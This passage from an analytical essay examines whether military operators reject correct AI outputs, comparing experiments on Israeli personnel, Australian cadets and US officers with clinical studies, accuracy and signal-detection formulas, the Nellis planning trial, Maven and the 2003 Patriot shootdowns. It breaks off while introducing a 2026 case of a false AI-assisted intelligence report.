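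Higher stakes can raise rejection without changing anyone's trust. Suppose an officer approves a strike only when at least 70% sure of the target, or at least 85% sure if several civilians are nearby. The officer believes that human analysts identify targets correctly 90% of the time and the system 80% of the time. The officer will then approve targets from both when no civilians are nearby, but only the analysts' targets when several are.

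Whether this officer under-trusts the system depends on how accurate it is. The officer's trust is well calibrated if the system is right 80% of the time, but if it is as accurate as the analysts, the officer is rejecting targets that meet the officer's own standard.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The most direct military evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the AI or human officers.

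The University of Haifa project description *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* suggests that personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability. Many legal scholars had assumed that personnel would defer to AI, and press reports of operators in Gaza approving AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds also suggested deference.

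*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human officers, especially when collateral damage would be high. The paper's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

The officer with two thresholds would produce the same effect of collateral damage. Participants may have trusted the AI less in dangerous cases, or they may have trusted it slightly less in every case but let this change their decisions only when civilians were at risk. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask participants how likely they thought each target was to be genuine, as well as whether they would strike it.

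The experiments show an aversion to the source of the information, but not how often people reject correct outputs. The researchers measured willingness to approve a strike, and refusing one is sometimes the right decision. Willingness also depends on factors unrelated to AI. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, which cites the paper's tables, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary.

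Shereshevsky also says that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but a preference for human officers does not rule it out. If participants approved 90% of the strikes proposed by human officers and 80% of those proposed by the AI, when only 60% of each deserved approval, they would favor the officers but still approve too many of the AI's proposals. Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the actual gap but not its size, and he urges caution because this is a single study.

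### What an unexplained output leaves out

Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and the human officers. The abstract says only that "explainable AI" features, which show people what an output is based on, reduced the aversion. The reader who commented on Schneier's post says the second experiment supplied this detail as three pieces of source data for each strike. If the first experiment supplied none, the comparison is between two experiments that may also have differed in other ways.

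An officer can have good reason to reject an unexplained output that they would accept if they saw the evidence for it. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets and 80 are correct. Two independent sources support 60 of the targets, and 57 of those are correct. A single source supports the other 40, and 23 of those are correct. An officer who must be 85% sure of a target, and sees only the system's overall accuracy of 80%, will reject all 100.

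If the system also shows the sources, and the officer knows how reliable each kind of support is, they can approve the 60 better-supported targets. They will then reject 23 correct targets instead of 80, but will approve three wrong ones. The officer already knew the system's accuracy, so the extra rejections came from missing information rather than under-trust.

The gap in the Israeli experiments could have closed because participants approved more of the AI's strikes once they saw the evidence, or because they approved fewer of the human officers' strikes when the evidence was thinner than they had assumed. Only the first explanation would mean that participants rejected fewer of the AI's outputs. According to the abstract, the added features encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, which is consistent with both explanations.

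Explanations may also help self-described experts less. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but that self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations concerned user-interface settings, so fear of a lethal mistake is unlikely to explain their reluctance.

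### Australian cadets and labels on the screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others tested whether AI labels affected decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past the colleagues. The trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

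In one setting, the stranger held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips also had boxes and labels imitating object-recognition software, and the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. They counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that cadets gave the labels little weight and relied on their own eyes. They note that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume people will take its outputs into account, and they argue that researchers should test this assumption.

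Cadets often misjudged what they saw. If the published model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates imply that in the sharper clips from the first setting, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he or she held a camera. They would therefore have shot most of the people holding cameras, and a correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes. In the sharper clips from the second setting, cadets were right about 95% of the time on average, so there were few mistakes for a label to prevent.

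The study had only 81 participants, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. For the sharper clips from the first setting, the estimated effect of correct labels is zero, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of about a third in the odds of a correct decision to an increase of about half, compared with the average across all labelling conditions. The margins are wider for the blurrier clips, where cadets had most reason to want help.

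Even if the cadets did ignore the labels, they may have been right to. The researchers had warned them that labels could be inaccurate, and used as many scenarios with incorrect labels as with correct ones. A cadet who noticed how often the labels were wrong had little reason to follow them. Even a correct "rifle" label was not enough to decide whether to shoot, because the briefing said that civilians in the area carried weapons.

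Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made cadets sceptical, and that people also tend to prefer their own senses to unfamiliar technology, especially when the stakes are high. The experiment cannot show whether high stakes contributed, because every clip involved a decision about lethal force. It also did not test labels from a human spotter, which cadets might have ignored just as readily.

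### What changes senior officers' trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment that varied the stakes directly. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran it in October 2023 with officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. A conjoint experiment shows people descriptions of something and randomly varies its many features. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature matters, because the effects of the others average out.

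The officers read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful adversary. Each officer rated nine versions, from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists the average effect on trust of changing one feature.

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number | −0.31 |
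| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, equivalent to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Officers were particularly wary of full autonomy in strikes. They trusted systems under US regulation about as much as those under international regulation. It made no detectable difference whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

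The effect of civilian deaths probably reflects more than doubts about accuracy. The descriptions told officers how many civilians had died, which nobody knows when deciding whether to accept an output. One officer wrote, "I distrust fielding any system that can cause 1k–2k civilian casualties" to save at most two soldiers. That officer was objecting to using the system, and could have objected even if it identified every target correctly.

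The effect of precision is closer to what calibrated trust requires, because officers gave higher ratings to more accurate systems. Some said that accuracy would raise their trust only up to a point. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. This could be under-trust, or the ordinary caution of someone who would never fully trust a human adviser either. The experiment measured officers' attitudes to a described technology and gave them no outputs to accept or reject.

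A 2019 study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, cited by Lushenko, suggests that soldiers become more reluctant to depend on a remote system when their comrades' lives are at stake. It found that ground controllers, the soldiers who direct aircraft onto targets, preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Human pilots fly such drones remotely, so this is not evidence that controllers reject algorithms.

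The operator's own safety may also be at stake. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions tests by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. He may have been right, and a single case doesn't show how often pilots do this.

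### Blame for following a machine and for overruling it

An officer deciding whether to accept an output may also think about who will have to answer for a mistake. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability from accountability. A system is traceable if investigators can use logs and other records to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability means that a person must answer for the consequences, even when the log is complete.

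The officer can be wrong by following an incorrect output or by overruling a correct one. If they care only about avoiding blame, and *p* is the probability that the output is correct, they will follow it when:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{blame for following a wrong output}}{\text{blame for overruling a correct one}}$$

Suppose an officer would get 20 times as much blame for following a wrong output as for rejecting a correct one. The officer will then follow only outputs that are more than 95% likely to be correct. But if a strike on the wrong target does only four times as much harm as letting a real one go, the officer should follow any output that is more than 80% likely to be correct to minimise harm. The officer will therefore reject an output that is 90% likely to be correct, even if they know exactly how accurate the system is and following the output would do less harm on average.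 One of the officers in Lushenko's experiment gave a similar figure, asking for accuracy above 95% from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

Blame for strikes may well be this lopsided, because a strike on the wrong people can lead to an investigation, while no one may ever find out that an officer overruled a correct identification. For warnings, the imbalance can be reversed. If an officer dismisses a missile warning and the missile hits, everyone will know, as they did when the commander of the USS Stark held his fire in 1987. Fear of blame could therefore make the same officer too quick to reject a proposed strike and too quick to accept a warning of attack.

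People may also blame the machine, which would make following it safer for the officer. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less guilt when they defer to a system because they share responsibility with it or with the commanders who authorised it. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) studied how much the US public blames drone operators when a mistake kills civilians, and how the drone's autonomy affects that blame. Lushenko cites this study and others as evidence that people tend to blame machines for the mistakes of human-machine teams. If people placed three-quarters of the blame for a wrong strike in the example on the machine, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5, and the officer would follow outputs that were more than 83% likely to be correct.

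The American evidence that blame affects officers' trust is indirect. Officers who thought Congress should approve the military's use of AI rated their trust 0.14 higher, and Lushenko suggests that such approval could shield commanders when something goes wrong. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and these officers may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Lushenko also suggests that international regulation may spread accountability for civilian deaths, but officers could equally have valued it because they expected it to prevent some of those deaths.

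Operators may also reject unexplained outputs because they fear being blamed for acting on them. An officer who approves a strike on a human analyst's advice can tell an inquiry what the analyst said, and the inquiry can question the analyst. If a system displays only a target, the officer can cite little beyond the system's general record. The extra detail in the Israeli experiments may have helped participants to judge the strikes, or given them a way to defend their decisions. Researchers could distinguish these effects by telling some participants that an inquiry would later receive the system's evidence, without showing them that evidence before they decided. If those participants approved more strikes than participants who were not told this, the need for a defence would be part of the explanation.

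## What rejected outputs cost

When operators reject correct outputs, the loss to their force depends on how often they would be wrong on their own, how often the system could correct those errors, and how often they accept the corrections.

### The accuracy of operator and system together

Suppose an operator working alone is right in a share *h* of cases. In a share *p* of all cases only the system is right, and in a share *q* only the operator is. The operator accepts a share *r* of the correct contradicting outputs, and each acceptance turns a wrong answer into a right one. They also accept a share *s* of the wrong contradicting outputs, and each of those turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their accuracy with the system is therefore:

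$$\text{accuracy together} = h + r \times p - s \times q$$

The rejection rate used so far is 1 − *r*.

If the operator is right 75% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only the system is right in 22.5% of cases (0.25 × 0.90) and only the operator in 7.5% (0.75 × 0.10). The result then depends on what the operator accepts:

| What the operator accepts | *r* | *s* | Accuracy together |
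|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that contradicts them | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| A tenth of correct outputs, three-tenths of wrong ones | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Half of correct outputs, a tenth of wrong ones | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.5% |
| 70% of both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 85.5% |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Every correct output and no wrong ones | 1 | 0 | 97.5% |

In the second row, the operator makes as many new mistakes as they correct, so a system that is right 90% of the time adds nothing.

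All the gain in accuracy comes from outputs that contradict the operator. This operator and system agree on 70% of cases, and in those cases the output doesn't change the operator's answer. Agreement can still be useful, because a confirmed identification may let an officer act sooner or with more confidence. But an operator who accepts every output that confirms their view and rejects the rest could be very happy with the system and still be right only 75% of the time.

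Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a closely related formula, in which final accuracy is the share of outputs that people correctly accept plus the share they correctly override. They warn that accuracy alone can hide how people use a system. In the table, an operator who uses some judgement in accepting outputs and one who accepts 70% at random both reach 85.5% accuracy.

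The formula assumes that operators never abandon an answer the system confirms, and that having the system does not make their own first judgement less careful. When there are more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can also disagree and both be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses the example of sorting images into 1,000 classes, where this can easily happen. Switching from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy unchanged, so those cases belong in neither *p* nor *q*.

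The 97.5% in the last row is a ceiling that operators should not expect to reach, because they would have to know which outputs were correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing a human-AI team's performance with the best it could actually attain.

### Why a better system may help very little

An operator gets more right answers than the system alone only by rejecting more wrong outputs than correct ones. Among the contradicting outputs in the example, correct ones are three times as common as wrong ones, so even an operator who rejects every wrong output must accept more than two-thirds of the correct ones to do better than the system.

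*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this for teams in which the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision follows any answer they share. Such a team is more accurate than either alone only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the person's answer is used.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as systems improve. If the system were right 99% of the time, the operator in the example would have to accept about 97% of the correct outputs that contradicted their own judgment to match its accuracy. An operator who still accepted half of the correct ones and a tenth of the wrong ones would be right 87.3% of the time. Improving the system from 90% to 99% would therefore raise the operator's accuracy by less than two points.

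People do seem to adjust too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) had 127 participants perform a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their results with those of an optimal strategy. Participants always fell short, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when a force would most want its operators to use the aid.

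### Shared mistakes and unequal harm

An operator and a system that look at the same drone footage will often be fooled by the same smoke or camouflage. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

Here *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>M</sub> are the error rates of the human and the machine, 25% and 10% in the example. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 6.4%, which reduces *p* to 18.6% and *q* to 3.6%.

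Accepting every output still gives 90%, because *p* and *q* shrink by the same amount. But the ceiling falls from 97.5% to 93.6%, and the accuracy of the operator who accepts half of the correct outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones falls from 85.5% to 83.9%. The system is now right in 84% of disagreements instead of 75%. Operators who tend to make the same mistakes as a system therefore have less reason to overrule it, although they may feel more confident because they agree with its outputs so often.

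The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. Over 2,000 vehicles, the operator who accepts half of the correct outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones corrects 225 of their own mistakes and makes 15 new ones. For this operator, the system does more harm than good only if each new mistake does more than 15 times the damage of each one avoided. An operator who accepts everything corrects 450 mistakes and makes 150 new ones, so the threshold falls to three times.

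Two operators with the same accuracy can also cause very different harm. An operator who mostly rejects correct "hostile" labels will let attackers through, while one who mostly rejects correct "civilian" labels may fire on civilians. To measure the harm from rejection, an armed force would have to work out *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* separately for each kind of output.

### The formula applied to seven clinical studies

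Campagner and colleagues also compiled data from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts of right and wrong answers at each stage are enough to calculate *r* and *s*:

| Diagnostic task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct contradicting outputs accepted | Wrong contradicting outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
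| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

In the ECG study, for example, the AI was right and the clinician wrong in 173 of 840 readings. Clinicians accepted 71 of those correct outputs, along with 12 of the 83 wrong outputs that contradicted their own correct reading. That raised their accuracy from 59% to 66%. Accepting every output would have raised it to 70%, and accepting only the correct ones would have raised it to 80%.

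In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using it did worse than it did alone. They fell short of the AI because they overruled it too often. They accepted no more than about 15% of the wrong outputs that contradicted a right answer, but they rejected between 59% and 84% of the correct outputs that contradicted a wrong one. Campagner and colleagues call the shortfall a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting its mistakes, although their own counts are evidence for the opposite.

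Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, including those four, so the clinicians had no long experience with a real product. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Clinicians accepted correct outputs far more often in the two studies with a real AI than in the other five, but two studies are too few to show that the real AI was the reason.

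### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

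The average combines two opposite results. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when the people were more accurate (*g* = 0.46). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, in which the AI was 73% accurate on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it.

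Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but some of the split could arise without any such difference in judgment. The operator who is right 75% of the time, and who accepts half of the correct contradicting outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones, ends up 4.5 percentage points below a system that is right 90% of the time. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same acceptance rates give 91.5%, which is higher than either alone. The operator is equally able to tell good outputs from bad in both cases, but the result is compared with the system's 90% in the first case and the operator's own 90% in the second.

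Under-trust may explain why some teams did worse than a stronger AI working alone. If people choose between their own answer and the AI's, they can do worse than the AI only by rejecting correct outputs. Accepting wrong outputs cannot make them less accurate than the AI, because the AI makes the same mistakes alone. The reviews do not show whether these people knew how accurate the AI was, so some rejections may have been reasonable at the time.

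Most of these experiments were civilian, but some of the tasks resemble military surveillance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists baggage screening and face matching among the tasks in which people using AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. The baggage studies included expert screeners.

Later evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss from combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone. But in a newer review of generative AI, reported in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) again found a loss against the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), along with a gain over people alone (*g* = 0.53).

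The second figure is less reliable. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer review came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The tasks in both reviews varied widely, so neither average predicts what would happen with a particular military system.

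None of this justifies removing the operator. Armed forces keep people in charge of decisions to use force for legal and moral reasons, and an operator may be the only safeguard in situations the system was not built for. Since people will still make these decisions, it is more useful to compare how they perform now with how they could perform if they used the system better.

### The Nellis planning trial

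US Air Force figures suggest how much a planning tool might add. In September 2025, the service's Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas held the third of its DASH experiments, in which American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools worked on problems such as planning a strike or moving aircraft to a new base. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

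Suppose those figures held in practice and the errors were independent. If planners adopted the tool's good plans in only half of the cases where their own would fail, and its bad plans in a tenth of the cases where their own would work, they would have a viable plan about 73% of the time. That is much better than 48%, but they would still miss half of the possible gain.

The comparison favours the software, however. The 97% figure comes from the best of several tools, whose developer had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material beforehand. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the human participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). One participant was a junior airman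 with no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund also said that drawing up plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The previous experiment in the series had a much less dramatic result, with the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people, though far faster. "Viable" is also a modest standard, since a viable plan may still be a poor one. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes viability as essentially whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces.

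The published accounts do not report how often anyone rejected a viable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said she was sceptical at first but came to see the tools as a good starting point, and she described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". Planners who finish an incomplete plan neither accept nor reject it, which is another reason the formula fits identifications better than plans.

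### Time lost to rechecking

An officer who distrusts a planning tool may not reject its plan outright. They may build their own plan and compare the two. If they then adopt the better one, they keep the tool's accuracy but lose its speed. If the tool takes *t* minutes, an officer takes *T* minutes to build a plan, and they do so for a share *c* of the tool's plans, the average time is:

$$\text{minutes per plan} = t + c \times T$$

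At the Nellis figures of 1 minute per plan with the tool and 19 without it, an officer who rebuilds half of the plans takes 10.5 minutes on average, which loses more than half of the time the tool saves. An officer who rebuilds every plan takes 20 minutes, longer than without the tool. This officer's final decisions would still include many accepted plans, so the loss would appear only in the timings.

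Some checking is worthwhile. According to the War on the Rocks essay, the trial still needed experienced operators to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine's options unworkable. If a five-minute check of fuel and timings finds most of the bad plans, the officer finishes in six minutes instead of 20.

Rechecking an identification takes less work than rechecking a plan, because an operator can often tell at a glance whether they disagree with a label and look harder only when they do. With a plan, they may not know whether they disagree until they have worked through the problem themselves. If an attack is minutes away, confirming a correct warning too late has the same effect as rejecting it.

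### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, to find and process targets in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. It did so with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff.

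Probasco based her report on interviews, one exercise her team attended, and public documents. She studied how the corps developed the system and left out operational details because it was still in use. The passage does not define "performance" or report how many identifications were correct. It also compares an exercise with a war and may count the two groups of staff differently. In a commentary republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that AI works in targeting only because countless people elsewhere keep the process running.

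Some of the saving would remain even if analysts rejected many of the system's identifications, because Maven also gives soldiers direct access to satellite images and passes requests digitally from analysts to commanders and firing units. Under-trust would most affect the software that highlights possible targets for analysts, and Probasco gives no separate figure for its contribution.

The Army's goal would leave little time for rechecking. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If they spent five minutes on every target, they would get through only 240 in an hour.

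More recent figures also measure speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the system with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. A count of targets struck does not show how many the system identified correctly, or how many correct identifications analysts rejected.

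### No estimate from the field

There seems to be no public field estimate of what armed forces lose by rejecting correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited. To produce an estimate, a force would have to record what operators thought before they saw an output, what the system displayed, what the operators decided and what turned out to be true. The truth would be hardest to establish for targets that analysts had dismissed.

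Experiments cannot yet establish how much accuracy is lost when operators reject correct outputs. The West Point results are consistent with cadets rejecting between a fifth and four-fifths of the correct outputs that contradicted their own judgments, while accepting about a tenth of the wrong ones. For the operator who is right 75% of the time and the system that is right 90% of the time, those rates would give a combined accuracy between 79% and 92%. At the highest rejection rate, the system would add less than four points to the operator's accuracy. At the lowest, the operator and system together would be more accurate than the system alone.

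## Under-trust and over-trust compared

An armed force could end under-trust by ordering its operators to accept every AI output, but they would then also accept the wrong outputs they now catch. Pushing operators to accept or reject more outputs reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas helping them tell correct outputs from wrong ones can reduce both.

### The threshold for accepting an output

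Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s. It provides separate measures of how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes.

When an output contradicts an operator, they can look at the evidence again and form an impression of how likely the output is to be correct. Correct outputs usually make a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap, because a wrong label can look convincing and a correct one can look absurd. The operator accepts the output if the impression passes a threshold. In the usual model, the impressions made by correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d*′ (d-prime), which measures how well the operator discriminates:

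$$d' = z(r) - z(s)$$

As in the accuracy formula, *r* is the share of correct contradicting outputs that the operator accepts, and *s* is the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. At a *d*′ of 0, the operator accepts wrong and correct outputs at the same rate.

In the table, which uses invented numbers, each operator sees 100 contradicting outputs, 75 correct and 25 wrong. Rejecting a correct output counts as 1 unit of harm, and accepting a wrong one counts as 4.

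| Discrimination | Threshold | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*′ = 1 | low | 16% | 50% | 62 |
| *d*′ = 1 | medium | 31% | 31% | 54 |
| *d*′ = 1 | high | 69% | 7% | 59 |
| *d*′ = 2 | medium | 16% | 16% | 28 |

At a *d*′ of 1, raising the threshold from low to high nearly eliminates accepted errors but makes the operator reject more than two-thirds of the correct outputs. No threshold would bring this operator's total harm below about 53. An operator with a *d*′ of 2 does about half as much harm with a medium threshold.

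Over-trust lowers the threshold of evidence an operator needs to accept an output, because the operator already assumes that it is probably correct. Under-trust raises the threshold, but so can a well-founded concern about the harm a wrong output would do.

Warnings about past mistakes, fear of blame and orders to approve faster mainly move the threshold for accepting an output. Operators are better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones when they can see the evidence behind an output or know where the system tends to fail. Two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues compiled show how much this ability can vary. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians in both the knee MRI study and the spinal X-ray study accepted about a tenth of its wrong outputs, but they accepted 16% of its correct outputs in the knee study and 81% in the spinal study. Those rates give a *d*′ of about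 0.35 for the knee scans and 2.2 for the X-rays, although the two studies also used different AI systems and clinicians.

The West Point cadets also seem to have differed from the public more in how well they told correct advice from wrong advice than in how willing they were to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets followed less wrong advice than the public but rejected correct advice about equally often. A stricter threshold alone should have made them reject more of both. This fits the study's conclusion that reducing one failure does not automatically reduce the other. The comparison is uncertain, however, because of how the study counted rejections.

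### How one person can show both failures

Kahn and colleagues also argue that high automation bias necessarily means low algorithm aversion. This holds for an operator who accepts nearly every output, but not for one who is bad at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. An operator who flips a coin to decide whether to accept outputs that contradict their own judgment will accept about half of the wrong ones and reject about half of the correct ones.

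People can also set different thresholds for accepting AI outputs on different tasks. An analyst who has spent ten years identifying warships from photographs may overrule an AI's correct ship identification because they are sure of their own eye, then accept its wrong claim about a cargo manifest full of chemical names because they have no opinion of their own to compare it with. A questionnaire about the analyst's general trust in AI would not detect either error.

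The system's reliability may vary just as much between the two tasks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading language models made things up on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries. The figures describe older models, but an operator who uses one chatbot for several jobs still needs a different level of trust for each.

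The same operator may come to distrust one system after an early, visible mistake and grow careless with another after a long run of correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

An operator can both under-trust and over-trust the same warning system. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong output. An operator who has heard hundreds of false alarms may ignore the next alarm but still treat silence as proof that nothing is coming. They under-trust the alarms, and they also over-trust the silence if the system misses more threats than they think.

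### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The usual military example of over-trust is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew. Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy jet, according to SpaceNews. The F-16 bombed the battery's radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* put the death toll from the two shootdowns at three.

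Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. The US Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged the missile defence a "substantial success".

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, blamed a lack of vigilance among crews and "unwarranted trust in automation". A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado noted that the Army itself trained Patriot crews to trust the system, react quickly and engage early. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

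Over-trust was only part of the cause. The Tornado's descent towards its base matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British board thought those criteria were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board wrote that the problem behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise" and that it could not understand why nobody had fixed it properly.

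The crews also could not easily tell that the system's assumptions no longer held. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automatic operation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. But the United States and its allies soon controlled the air, so most aircraft in the sky were friendly, and even rare misclassifications could account for a large share of the apparent threats. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, later warned that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

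The people who wrote the doctrine and ran the training were therefore partly responsible for the excess trust. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as a case study in organisational policies and procedures. Advice to trust the automation less could have saved the Tornado but would not have helped aboard the Vincennes, where the crew did not use the correct data they had.

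### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their sources called the intelligence report "entirely false".

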